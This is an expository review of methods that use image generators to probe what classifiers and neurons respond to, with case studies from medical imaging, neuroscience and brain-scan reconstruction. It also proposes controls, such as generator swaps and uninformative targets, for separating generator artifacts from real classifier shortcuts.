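StyleGAN2 learned to generate faces without information from the classifiers, so it may leave out a feature they use. Some medical studies reduce this risk by using the target classifier to train the generator. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, does this for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps. The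 journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, ten generators in all. One collection contained ordinary clinical photographs, and the other contained dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator receives a photograph x and a target score c, and returns an altered picture G(x, c). Its training has three aims:

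- The classifier's score f(G(x, c)) should be close to c.
- A discriminator should be unable to tell the altered picture from a photograph.
- Changing the picture back should approximately restore the original, so that G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x when c is the original score.

DeGrave and colleagues reduced the weight on the last aim from 100 to 3 so that people could see the changes. How much a picture changes therefore depends partly on this weight.

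They also fixed a fault in the method they had adapted. Its discriminator compared each altered picture with photographs that received a similar score from the classifier. The generator could therefore learn to add anything common in high-scoring photographs, even if it had no effect on the score. To test this, they trained a classifier on photographs without red dots, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma photograph used to train the generators. The classifier could not have learned to use the dot, but the original method changed it anyway. When the discriminator instead compared altered pictures with photographs of any score, the generator did not change the dot.

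Unlike in the trojan benchmarks, a method passes this test by not reporting an association that the classifier lacks. DeGrave and colleagues go further and say their method shows that every attribute that differs between two altered pictures matters to the classifier. The dot test doesn't establish this, because a generator can easily change a mole without changing a dot in the corner, but skin tone and lighting affect the same pixels and are harder to change separately.

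Next, two dermatologists compared pairs of altered pictures made from the same photograph. A classifier had scored one picture in each pair as benign and the other as malignant, but the dermatologists didn't know which was which. They said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words and later mostly by choosing from a list based on those answers. The study used 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic photographs. It included a photograph only if, for each of the five classifiers, the resulting pair had no obvious artifacts and the classifier scored both pictures as intended.

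The most common difference was a darker growth, which usually made a "malignant" answer more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The surrounding skin also differed, including in its hair, brown spots and pinkness. These differences have less obvious medical relevance, and their effects varied between classifiers.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pinkness on real images by using a formula to shift the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic photographs. Making the photographs pinker lowered the malignancy scores from one classifier, DeepDerm, and raised those from another, Scanoma, consistent with the generated pairs. The test used no generator, so the sensitivity to colour can't be a generator artifact.

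The check also shows that how often people notice a feature is a poor measure of its effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm's score changed most on the real photographs, dropping by 0.17. DeGrave and colleagues explain that the frequency also depends on the generator, how many photographs the feature could apply to, and how easily people see it.

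Most of the other findings had no such check, because the researchers could not reliably edit a pigment pattern alone, for instance. One of these findings, which matters for fairness, is that darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical pictures and consistently went with "malignant". It appeared most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on pictures of light skin. The darkening could represent a darker skin tone, a dimmer light or a different camera setting, and DeGrave and colleagues say they can't tell these apart from their pictures. Dimming real photographs by formula would measure the effect of exposure alone. Testing skin tone would require photographs of people with different skin tones under the same lighting.

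A generator trained with the classifier's gradients may also learn to add hidden noise, as in the ladybug that scored as a weevil. The dermatologists could list only what they saw. The colour test rules out hidden noise as the sole explanation for pinkness, but not for features that nobody tested on photographs.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues also used the classifier to train the generator in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), but tried to change one attribute at a time. Their method, StylEx, trains a version of StyleGAN2 on the same images as the classifier. The generator receives the classifier's score for each image and has to rebuild the image so that it gets a similar score. The researchers then change each of the generator's internal coordinates separately. They keep those that often change the classifier's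 output by more than 0.15, and drop any that raise the output for some images and lower it for others.

They applied StylEx to eight tasks using photographs of the outer eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. For each type of image, a panel that included a medical specialist, machine-learning engineers and social scientists discussed what the coordinates seemed to change and why that might help the classifier. Some coordinates seemed to change familiar signs of disease, such as spokes in the lens for cataract and an enlarged heart for an abnormal X-ray.

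A less expected result came from a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye. Increasing one coordinate appeared to make eyeliner thicker and denser, and it raised the scores for both low haemoglobin and female sex. The panel suggested that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

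This is a plausible shortcut, but the coordinate may also change eyelashes, skin or other features that make an eye look female. Eyeliner might then be only the most noticeable part of the change. An easy check with natural images would be to photograph the same eyes before and after someone applies eyeliner. Haemoglobin wouldn't change in those few minutes, so the score shouldn't change either.

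An expert's explanation can't replace this kind of check. For a classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the score for "Black". The panel had expected the opposite, because hospitals take bedside X-rays of Black patients more often, and these tend to show a higher collarbone. The panel then suggested the training data might have an unusual mix of patients. Lang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether overexposure or underexposure makes an X-ray look "abnormal" to the classifier. Their explanation, that sicker patients have bedside X-rays of more variable quality, could fit either one. They present their findings as hypotheses for further research and say the method isn't designed to establish causes.

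### Backgrounds that don't follow the prompt

Attributes can be entangled even when no one adjusts a latent. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for waterbirds on land. More than half of the pictures they show contain water, even though they included "water" in the negative prompt, which lists what the model should leave out. They don't report a rate for a larger sample.

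A researcher who assumed that the pictures matched their prompts would underestimate a shortcut. In a hypothetical example, water in the background raises a classifier's "waterbird" score by 0.40. If all the "on water" pictures and half of the "on land" pictures contain water, the average scores will differ by only 0.20. Asking people only whether each picture shows a waterbird wouldn't reveal the problem, because the birds are correct. They would also have to be asked whether the picture contains water.

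Basu and colleagues wanted these pictures for training classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset made without a generator. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of land or water, so they could choose the background independently of the bird. But the results often look unnatural, and a cut-out bird keeps traces of its original scene. For example, a duck photographed while swimming has no visible feet when pasted onto a lawn.

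Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared generated backgrounds with no background. They tested a diffusion classifier, which uses a text-to-image model, in this case Stable Diffusion 2, to recognise objects. It adds noise to a picture, measures how well the model predicts that noise with each possible caption, and picks the caption with the smallest error. They compared it with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on 525 pictures from 20 classes.

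| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the object's class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Both classifiers did better with backgrounds generated from the class name than with the original ones. The generator may have filled these backgrounds with things typical of the class, which would have given the classifiers extra clues. Removing the background avoids this problem. OpenCLIP then lost less than half a point, so the objects were still recognisable, but the diffusion classifier lost 10 points. This is better evidence that the diffusion classifier relies on backgrounds than the results from any of the regenerated scenes, although a blank background is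 also unusual.

### Scenes composed by code

Fathi and colleagues also tested whether a classifier assigns a colour to the right object. Given a picture of an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, the classifier had to choose between the captions "an orange carrot and another object" and "a purple carrot and another object". A generator prompted to draw both objects might make one larger or more prominent. This would affect a diffusion classifier, which adds up its errors over the whole picture and so gives large objects more weight. In a separate test with scenes of two to five objects, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 95% when the largest object favoured the right answer and 59% when it favoured the wrong one.

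For most of their scenes, the researchers therefore had the generator DALL-E 3 draw each object alone, discarded pictures that lacked the intended attribute, and used code to place two objects side by side. This removes the generator's influence over which objects appear together and where they go. The generator still draws each object's surface, shading and outline, which may vary with the object's colour.

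Fathi and colleagues argue that such traces can't explain their results. With natural colours, the diffusion classifier chose the right colour 21% of the time and the other object's colour 64% of the time. With unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, it was right 62% of the time and chose the other object's colour 34% of the time. They summarise this with

bias = (rate of choosing the other object's colour − rate of choosing the right colour + 1) / 2

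which fell from 0.71 to 0.36, where 0.5 means that both choices are equally common. If a hidden trace of the generator had caused the errors, they reason, it should have caused them in the unnatural pictures too.

The natural-colour pictures were real photographs from an earlier study, while the unnatural ones came from DALL-E 3, so the comparison changes the source of the pictures as well as the colours. The photographs were also harder for the classifier before a second object was added. With a single object, it named the colour correctly in 78% of the photographs and all of the generated pictures.

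The photographs show that the bias exists without generated images, but it is unclear whether it shrank because of the unusual colours or because of the change in source. Fathi and colleagues extend their conclusion to shape, material and other attributes, for which they used only generated objects with typical attributes. They could separate the two explanations for colour by using DALL-E 3 to generate ordinary orange carrots and purple eggplants and combining them with the same code.

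## Searches for the images that excite a single neuron, and images reconstructed from brain scans

An attack through a generator usually raises a classifier's score for a class, but the same search works with any number that depends on the image. It can raise the activation of one unit in a neural network, such as the fiddler crab neuron that Augustin and colleagues studied, or the firing rate of a neuron in a monkey's brain. Neuroscientists also use generators to reconstruct what a person in a brain scanner is looking at. In both kinds of study, researchers have tried to measure how much of an image comes from the generator, and some of their controls are rare in work on classifiers.

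### Drawing what one unit prefers

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, looked for the picture that activates a given unit most. Earlier searches that changed pixels without any constraint had produced unrecognisable patterns, so they searched through a generator. It had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The search looks for

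y* = argmax_y [ Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

where y is the latent, Φ_h(x) is the activation of unit h for a picture x, and the small penalty λ = 0.005 discourages extreme latents.

One of the resulting pictures, for the "lawn mower" unit, contains grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is better evidence than a photograph that the unit responds to grass, since a photograph of a mower shows grass whether or not the unit uses it. But a generator trained on such photographs may also add grass because it appeared alongside mowers in them.

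They therefore tested whether their pictures showed "what the neurons prefer or what the prior prefers", meaning the generator's prior. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered photographs had rearranged quarters for one network, swapped colour channels for another and blurring for the third. The generator then drew pictures for both kinds of unit. Pictures for ordinary-class units often showed coherent objects in natural colours, while those for altered-class units showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail. Since the generator was the same for both, the differences came from the networks.

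This resembles a test with planted associations, because the researchers knew what each unit had learned. However, they judged the results by eye, and the alterations affected whole photographs, so none of them would show whether the generator adds grass to a mower. A closer test would be to train a network on mowers that never stand on grass, then look for grass in the images generated to excite its mower unit.

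The images for some units showed patches of fur instead of a whole dog, or a school bus half out of the frame. To test whether the generator was the cause, Nguyen and colleagues chose five such classes, where only 2% to 18% of the training photographs showed the object in a typical view. They moved the typical views into new classes and retrained the network. The images for the new units showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. The generator could evidently draw whole objects when the unit had been trained on typical views of them.

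Keeping the generator fixed also helps show how a network changes during training. Early on, the images generated for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 training steps they showed the garment. The change must have come from the network, though Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing the early version on photographs of people in the sea. They did test a video classifier on real footage. The videos generated for it jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that it didn't use the order of the frames, and shuffling the frames of a real video hardly changed its output.

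The pictures were best when the target was CaffeNet itself and worse for two networks with different architectures. The generator may suit those networks less well, or their greater depth may weaken the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that produced the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit, so a clear picture is not evidence of a strong response.

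### Searching without gradients

Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, describe XDream, a search that needs only the target's response to each picture. In each round, the generator turns 20 latents into pictures and the target responds to them. A genetic algorithm then draws pairs of latents as parents, choosing latent i with a probability proportional to

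w_i = exp((r_i − r_min) / k)

where r_i is the response to its picture, r_min is the lowest response in the round, and a smaller k favours the best latents more strongly. The algorithm mixes the parents' numbers and adds random changes to make the next 20 latents. After 500 rounds, the target has responded to 10,000 pictures. Someone who can query a classifier but not inspect it has the same information, and Xiao and Kreiman point out the similarity to attacks under that restriction.

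In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method on units of artificial networks, where they could compare its results with responses to a huge number of photographs. For example, the highest activation of a "goldfish" unit for any of 1.4 million photographs was 40.55, while the search found an image that reached 72.42. Preferred images can therefore exaggerate a feature beyond anything in the photographs, as GAN patches may do.

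The 2019 study compared eight generators that invert different layers of CaffeNet. Most of those built on the middle and later layers worked about equally well, but all eight belong to one family, DeePSiM. Xiao and Kreiman suspected that this family might be unusually suitable because its latents are features from an image classifier, which resemble features in other classifiers and in the visual cortex. They suggested trying BigGAN. The 2020 study reports similar results with a generator trained on photographs of places, but it is also a DeePSiM generator. Xiao and Kreiman also caution that a preferred picture can suggest hypotheses about a neuron but doesn't fully describe what it does.

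Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, used a DeePSiM generator to search for images that excite neurons in two monkeys. As a control, they ran the search to maximise closeness to a random latent instead of a neuron's response, so the resulting images did not depend on the brain. As another control, they shuffled the numbers within the final latents. They measured each image's complexity as the share of its frequency components needed to reconstruct it.

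| Pictures | Median complexity |
|---|---|
| Guided by neurons | 0.16 |
| Guided by a random target | 0.20 |
| Shuffled latents | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.49 |

Guiding the search with neurons made the pictures simpler, with a complexity of 0.16 compared with 0.20 when no neuron was used. Rose and colleagues also compare the guided pictures with photographs, which have a complexity of 0.49, and conclude that neurons can encode only limited complexity. But most of that gap may come from the generator, because the pictures made without a neuron were also much simpler than photographs.

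### Two generators on the same neurons

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compares two image generators, DeePSiM and BigGAN, on living neurons. DeePSiM mostly produces textures without whole objects, while BigGAN produces realistic objects. BigGAN's images were much closer to ImageNet photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 10, compared with 197 for DeePSiM. But DeePSiM was better at reconstructing arbitrary photographs, because BigGAN tended to produce an object regardless of the target.

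The researchers recorded from electrodes in two monkeys, in three areas that process visual information in succession: V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), which contributes to object recognition. Most electrodes picked up several neighbouring neurons, so each recording location is called a "site" rather than a neuron. In each session, the researchers chose one site and ran two searches at once, one through each generator. The monkey saw pictures from both searches in random order, each for a tenth of a second. A picture's score was the site's average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The study includes 154 sessions at 87 electrode locations.

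A search succeeded if firing in two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01).

| Area | DeePSiM succeeded | BigGAN succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

DeePSiM's success at the ten V1 sites shows that they had preferred pictures, though a researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded otherwise. BigGAN's success rate rose between V1 and PIT, so DeePSiM's falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that sites in later areas are just harder to excite.

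BigGAN's first pictures excited sites in V1, V4 and PIT more than DeePSiM's did. In V1 and V4, DeePSiM overtook BigGAN within a few rounds. Among sessions in which both searches succeeded, the final V4 response averaged 90% of the site's maximum with DeePSiM and 78% with BigGAN. In PIT, both averaged 82%, but BigGAN reached most of that level in about 18 rounds, compared with 22 for DeePSiM.

The averages in PIT were equal, but the timing of the firing differed. DeePSiM's pictures produced more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. Wang and Ponce conclude that PIT sites respond to textures first and to features of objects later. Two pictures can therefore receive the same score even though the target processes them differently.

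The result was different in artificial networks. When the researchers ran the same two searches on units of image classifiers, DeePSiM reached higher activations than the more realistic generator in every layer they tested, including the layer that classifies the object.

### What the paired pictures had in common

The two generators' pictures usually looked different overall but sometimes shared a detail. At one PIT site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSiM produced a patchwork of colours with a similar orange-red spot in the same place.

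To check whether such matches were more than coincidence, Wang and Ponce compared the two pictures from each session with mismatched pairs from different sessions. Similarity, measured with a classifier's features, averaged 0.414 for matched pairs and 0.397 for mismatched ones (p = 0.009). This difference is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.08. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a random matched pair would be more similar than a random mismatched pair only about 56% of the time.

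The mismatched pairs control for similarity that comes from the generators themselves. Both generators learned from ImageNet photographs, so both may tend to produce features such as eyes or rounded shapes, which would make any two of their pictures somewhat alike. That would raise the similarity of mismatched pairs too, so only the extra similarity of matched pairs can come from the site. Some of this extra similarity may still reflect the brain area rather than the individual site, because the mismatched pairs combined sites from different areas. Comparing each site only with others in the same area of the same monkey would remove that effect. Showing the monkey an orange-red spot by itself would test whether the shared detail is what excites the site.

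This design isolates the effect of the generator much better than a comparison of separate studies would. If one laboratory had used DeePSiM and another BigGAN, the results could also have differed because of the neurons, the monkeys or the quality of the recordings. Here both searches had the same target, used the same type of optimiser and were scored in the same way. Because their pictures alternated, a tired monkey or a drifting electrode would have affected both.

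The generators still differ in architecture, training and latents, and Wang and Ponce did not isolate which of these matters. They also had to give the two searches different step sizes, tuned on artificial networks. But a general advantage of one generator can't explain the whole pattern, because BigGAN did far worse than the other generator in V1 and about equally well in PIT.

They also examined where the BigGAN searches had stopped, using four monkeys. From the final latent z*, they moved a distance α in each of 10 to 20 directions v and measured the firing rate

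r(α) = f(G(z* + αv))

where f is the site's response. If the search has reached a peak, r should fall on both sides of α = 0. If it stopped on a slope, r should keep rising in some directions. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected firing gave a curve with a peak, and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weaker searches the shares were 25% and 36%. A disappointing picture may thus show only how far the search got.

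### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

To reconstruct images from brain activity, researchers scan a person looking at photographs and train a program to translate the activity into latents. When the person looks at a new photograph, the program translates the new activity into latents, and a generator turns them into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two such methods that use diffusion models and had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans.

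In one reconstruction study, researchers generated five pictures for each test photograph and kept the one most similar to the photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling the measurements from each small volume of brain tissue among the test photographs, which destroyed any connection between the activity and what the person had seen. They found that the best of the five pictures could still look like a convincing reconstruction, but they show only examples and don't report how often this happened.

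Because the selection uses the correct answer, chance alone can produce many matches. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the photographs in the dataset fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and that the test photographs closely resemble the training ones. Suppose a program ignores the brain scans and picks one of 40 equally common groups at random for each picture. A single picture would match the right group 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five would match 1 − (39/40)^5, or about 12%, of the time. Over 1,000 test photographs, that would give more than 100 matches to choose examples from.

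The translation step also limits what can come out. When it is a linear regression, as in both methods, every predicted latent is a weighted sum of the training latents,

ŷ = m_1 y_1 + m_2 y_2 + … + m_N y_N

and only the weights m_i depend on the new brain activity. If the training latents cluster around 40 subjects, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters, even for random activity. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". When they removed a whole subject, such as skiing, from the training data, the program often failed to identify that subject in any of the test scans.

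They also tried both methods on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test pictures belong to categories absent from the training set. Some of these pictures are simple geometric shapes, which the diffusion methods turned into realistic pictures that looked very different. An older method, which adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from the brain, gave faithful results on both datasets.

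The generators caused part of the problem. Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the true latents of a photograph instead of latents predicted from brain scans. The older method came close to the original photograph. The diffusion methods returned pictures with a similar subject but a different appearance, so better brain data could not have made them reproduce what the person saw.

Common accuracy scores can miss all this. In a pairwise test, a program has to tell the right photograph from another one. If the test set contains ten equally common categories, a program that recognises only the category will still be right 95% of the time.

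Realism is also a poor guide to whether a reconstruction is faithful, because a generator can make unfaithful reconstructions look realistic. Suppose that 20% of reconstructions are faithful and that all of those look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful ones also look realistic, then 83% of the realistic reconstructions are faithful. If the generator makes 95% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, that share drops to 21%. These figures are invented, but Shirakawa and colleagues make the same argument with Bayes' rule.

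### Controls that a later review recommends

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, gives a similar account of the failure. A powerful generator needs very little information from the brain. If the scan reveals only the category, the generator fills in a typical member of it. People may then mistake the added detail for information from the brain, and automatic scores may count it as such.

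Their main proposal is to measure how much a method's score drops when it receives the wrong brain activity:

Λ = average score with the right activity − average score with activity from another trial

The program, the generator and its random starting noise stay the same. Suppose a method identifies the right picture 80% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With brain activity from trials of other pictures, its accuracy is 50%, so Λ is 30 percentage points and the whole advantage over guessing depends on the brain activity. With activity recorded for a different picture in the same category, its accuracy is 75%, so only 5 of the 30 points depend on the particular picture and the other 25 come from the category.

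Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing the generator with true latents, reporting how much the training and test pictures overlap, and testing on categories that were absent from training. To avoid cherry-picking, researchers should fix the number of pictures and the rule for choosing among them beforehand, and draw their published examples at random. Zhang and colleagues applied their checklist to ten studies, none of which reported the test with true latents or the analysis of overlap. They describe the checklist and Λ as proposals that still need validation.

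### Applying these controls to attacks on classifiers

The comparison between paired generators is the method that applies most directly to classifiers. A researcher could run the "taxi" search through two generators, with the same classifier, scoring rule and number of queries, and compare the features that people name in the resulting pictures. Searches for other classes would supply the mismatched pairs. If awnings appear in both generators' pictures for "taxi" but equally often in their pictures for "mailbox", the agreement is stronger evidence about the generators than about the classifier's "taxi" class. A classifier's responses don't weaken or drift over time, so the searches don't need to alternate, and repeating them thousands of times is easy.

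The researcher could just as easily use an uninformative target. Following Rose and colleagues, they could steer the GAN towards random latents and show the results to the same people, without telling them which pictures came from the real search. If people name awnings as often in the control pictures, the name is poor evidence of a shortcut. If they name awnings only in the real ones, the classifier contributed something, though the researcher would still need to check the finding on natural images. Tests with randomised networks apply the same idea to the classifier.

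The rule against picking the best output applies fully to reconstruction but only partly to attacks. Choosing the reconstruction closest to the photograph uses the very image the program is supposed to reconstruct. In an attack, choosing the picture with the highest target score only extends the search, and the picture does fool the classifier. That choice misleads only when someone treats the chosen pictures as typical, as with the twelve clearest ambulances.

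A researcher who suspects that roof boxes affect the classifier's score could run a partial version of the test with true latents. They would find the latent that best rebuilds a photograph of an ambulance with a roof box. If the box is missing from the rebuilt image, or the classifier's score changes a lot, the generator is unsuitable for finding that shortcut.

The shuffled-data test doesn't carry over as neatly to attacks, because reconstruction decodes a signal while an attack optimises a response. A reconstructed picture can look convincing without depending on the brain at all, because nobody has to show it to the person in the scanner. In an attack, every picture goes back into the classifier. If someone shuffled the scores among the pictures in each round, the search would wander and usually fail visibly, with a low target score. A high score shows how the classifier responds to that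 picture, even if the generator supplied everything a person notices in it.

Reconstruction also has a correct answer, the photograph that the person saw. An attack on an ordinary classifier has none.

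## What the checks can establish alone and in combination

Without a correct answer to compare against, a researcher has to infer from other evidence whether a finding comes from the classifier or the generator. A successful search yields one score, f_t(G(z*)), which depends on both networks. A taxi score of 0.9 could arise because the classifier associates awnings with taxis and the generator draws awnings faithfully, or because the classifier has no such association but the generator draws stripes that happen to raise the score. Running the same search a thousand more times would measure the score more precisely but couldn't separate these explanations. To separate them, the researcher has to change one part of the set-up and keep the rest the same.

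### What each check rules out

| Check | Informative result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-image check | Photographs of the feature raise the score | An effect that exists only in generated pictures | Which part of the photographed object matters, and how common the effect is |
| Generator swap | Another generator's pictures have the same effect | A fault peculiar to the original generator | A fault that both generators share |
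| Second classifier | It labels the same pictures correctly | Pictures that would mislead any competent classifier | Noise or a drawing fault that affects only the target |
| Planted association | The search finds the known trigger | A method that can't find associations of this kind | Whether a given finding in an ordinary network is real |
| Human validation | People still see the intended class | Pictures that have changed class | Hidden noise, entanglement and unusual rendering |
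| Uninformative target | People don't name the feature in the control pictures | A feature that the generator supplies whatever the target | Whether the named feature is what raises the score |

Negative results are usually harder to interpret. Photographs may fail to raise the score because they show the wrong kind of awning, and a second generator may fail to do so because it rarely produces awnings.

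Passing several checks is weaker evidence if they can all miss the same fault. Suppose the awning finding really comes from the yellow paint that the GAN adds along with awnings. People still see an ambulance, and a second classifier that relies less on colour labels the pictures correctly. Another generator trained on similar photographs adds the same paint. Control pictures made without the classifier contain fewer awnings, because the search for "taxi" favours yellow and the GAN tends to produce awnings with yellow. The claim passes all four checks but is still wrong, because all four use generated pictures. If the checks were independent and each tripled the odds that the claim is true, even odds would rise to 81 to 1. If all four can miss the same fault, the odds might be closer to 3 to 1.

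Pasting in a photograph of an awning can separate the awning's effect from that of the ambulance's paint, since the photograph doesn't change the ambulance's colour. If the test detects no effect, planted associations can make that result more informative by showing whether the test could have detected a real shortcut. Suppose a researcher plants ten associations about as strong as the suspected one, pastes in photographs of their triggers in the same way, and detects eight. If the test also has a 5% false positive rate, a negative result for the awning multiplies the odds of a real shortcut by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

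### Two generators and two classifiers

Swapping the generator and adding a second classifier are more useful together than either is alone. A researcher can measure the awning's effect on the taxi score for every combination of two classifiers, A and B, and two generators, 1 and 2. These invented figures show four possible patterns.

| Pattern | A with 1 | A with 2 | B with 1 | B with 2 | Interaction |
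|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to classifier A | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Points to generator 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Only one pair | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| All four pairs | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The last column is

I = (E_A1 − E_A2) − (E_B1 − E_B2)

where E_A1 is the effect for classifier A with generator 1. It is large when changing the generator matters much more for one classifier than for the other.

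Every row starts with the same 0.42, the only result a single search would have found. If the effect appears for classifier A with both generators but not for B, A has probably learned something that B has not. If it appears for both classifiers with generator 1 but not with generator 2, the cause lies in how generator 1 draws awnings. Those drawings may still be accurate. Generator 1 may draw the striped awnings of real hotels while generator 2 draws plain ones, and both classifiers may have a real shortcut for stripes. An effect in all four classifier-generator pairs could come from a shortcut that both classifiers learned or a fault that both generators share.

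Averages can hide the single-pair pattern. In that row, classifier A's average effect is 0.21 higher than B's, and generator 1's is 0.20 higher than generator 2's. From the averages alone, a reader would infer a moderate weakness in A and a moderate fault in generator 1, although the effect appears only when the two are paired.

The interaction estimate is also noisy, because it combines four measurements. If each cell uses n separate pictures and the effect varies between pictures with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.11 for 30 pictures per cell and 0.03 for 400. Thirty pictures per cell would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.38 but not one of 0.10.

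A latent from generator 1 can't be used in generator 2, so the researcher has to give generator 2 a description instead, such as "an ambulance in front of a striped awning". If a hidden motif caused the effect, the description names the wrong feature. The effect then disappears with generator 2, and generator 1's awnings seem to be the cause. The researcher would discover the mistake by giving the same description to generator 1, because its new pictures would have no effect either.

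For flies on flowers, Wiles and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50 with both Imagen and DALL-E 2, but for a transformer only with Imagen. Testing the transformer on DALL-E 2's pictures would complete the grid of classifiers and generators. If the transformer labeled them "bee" about as often as the ResNet-50 did, most of DALL-E 2's higher rate would come from how it draws these flies. Wang and Ponce's brain recordings show that interactions between the generator and the system being tested can be large. BigGAN failed at every V1 site where DeePSiM succeeded, but the two did about equally well in PIT.

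### Is an effect in only one pair a flaw in the classifier?

Arguably, a failure that occurs with only one generator is still a fault in the classifier. Classifier A mislabels a picture that people recognise as an ambulance, and classifier B shows that a network can label it correctly. An attacker only needs to know that generator 1 works against A, and the printed patches that fooled Casper and colleagues' classifier show that generated features can work outside the computer. A filter that screens uploaded pictures will also receive some from generator 1 even if nobody is attacking it.

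The case against is that people usually want to know how the classifier handles the scenes it was built for, and the misleading stripes may never occur in a photograph. Small pixel changes fool nearly every ordinary classifier, so we learn little about this one from the mere existence of a misleading picture. An engineer who retrains A on generator 1's awnings may be fixing a problem that never arises in photographs while leaving a more common error in place.

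Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. The single-pair pattern shows a vulnerability, and how serious it is depends on where the classifier's pictures come from. The pattern doesn't show a shortcut as defined here, because a shortcut has to work in photographs, but it doesn't rule one out either. Generator 2 may be unable to draw the feature that matters, just as BigGAN apparently couldn't draw what V1 sites prefer, and classifier B may lack the shortcut. Photographs of striped awnings would distinguish a shortcut that only generator 1 can reveal from a fault that only classifier A responds to.

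### Generators that agree for the same reason

When a second generator reproduces a finding, the strength of the evidence for a real shortcut depends on how likely the generator would be to reproduce an artifact of the first. Suppose it would reproduce a real shortcut 80% of the time. If it would reproduce an artifact 10% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds of a real shortcut over an artifact by eight. If the generators were trained on the same pictures and it would reproduce an artifact 60% of the time, agreement raises those odds by only a third. Adding more generators with the same training data would hardly help.

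Generators do share tendencies, such as the heavy shadows that Bohacek and colleagues found under animals. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared a more varied group of generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The researchers made 1,000 faces with each generator using a neutral prompt and 1,000 for each of six emotions, 56,000 in all. With the neutral prompt, at least 78% of every generator's faces looked younger than 40. Prompts for anger, disgust, fear and sadness produced more male, White and older faces in both groups of generators. The researchers think the training data are the most likely cause, though they note that nobody has publicly audited the Chinese models' data in comparable depth.

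Some of the reported agreement comes from averaging. Wei and colleagues found that the average gender distributions of the Western and Chinese groups were much closer to each other than individual generators within a group were. Averages of four generators naturally differ less than single generators do. The share of female faces ranged from 3% to 95% among the Western generators and from 13% to 82% among the Chinese ones, while the group averages were 38% and 47%. A fairer comparison would split the eight generators into two groups of four at random and see whether their averages differ any less than the Western and Chinese averages do. A researcher who swapped one of these generators for another could get a very different gender balance but would nearly always get young faces.

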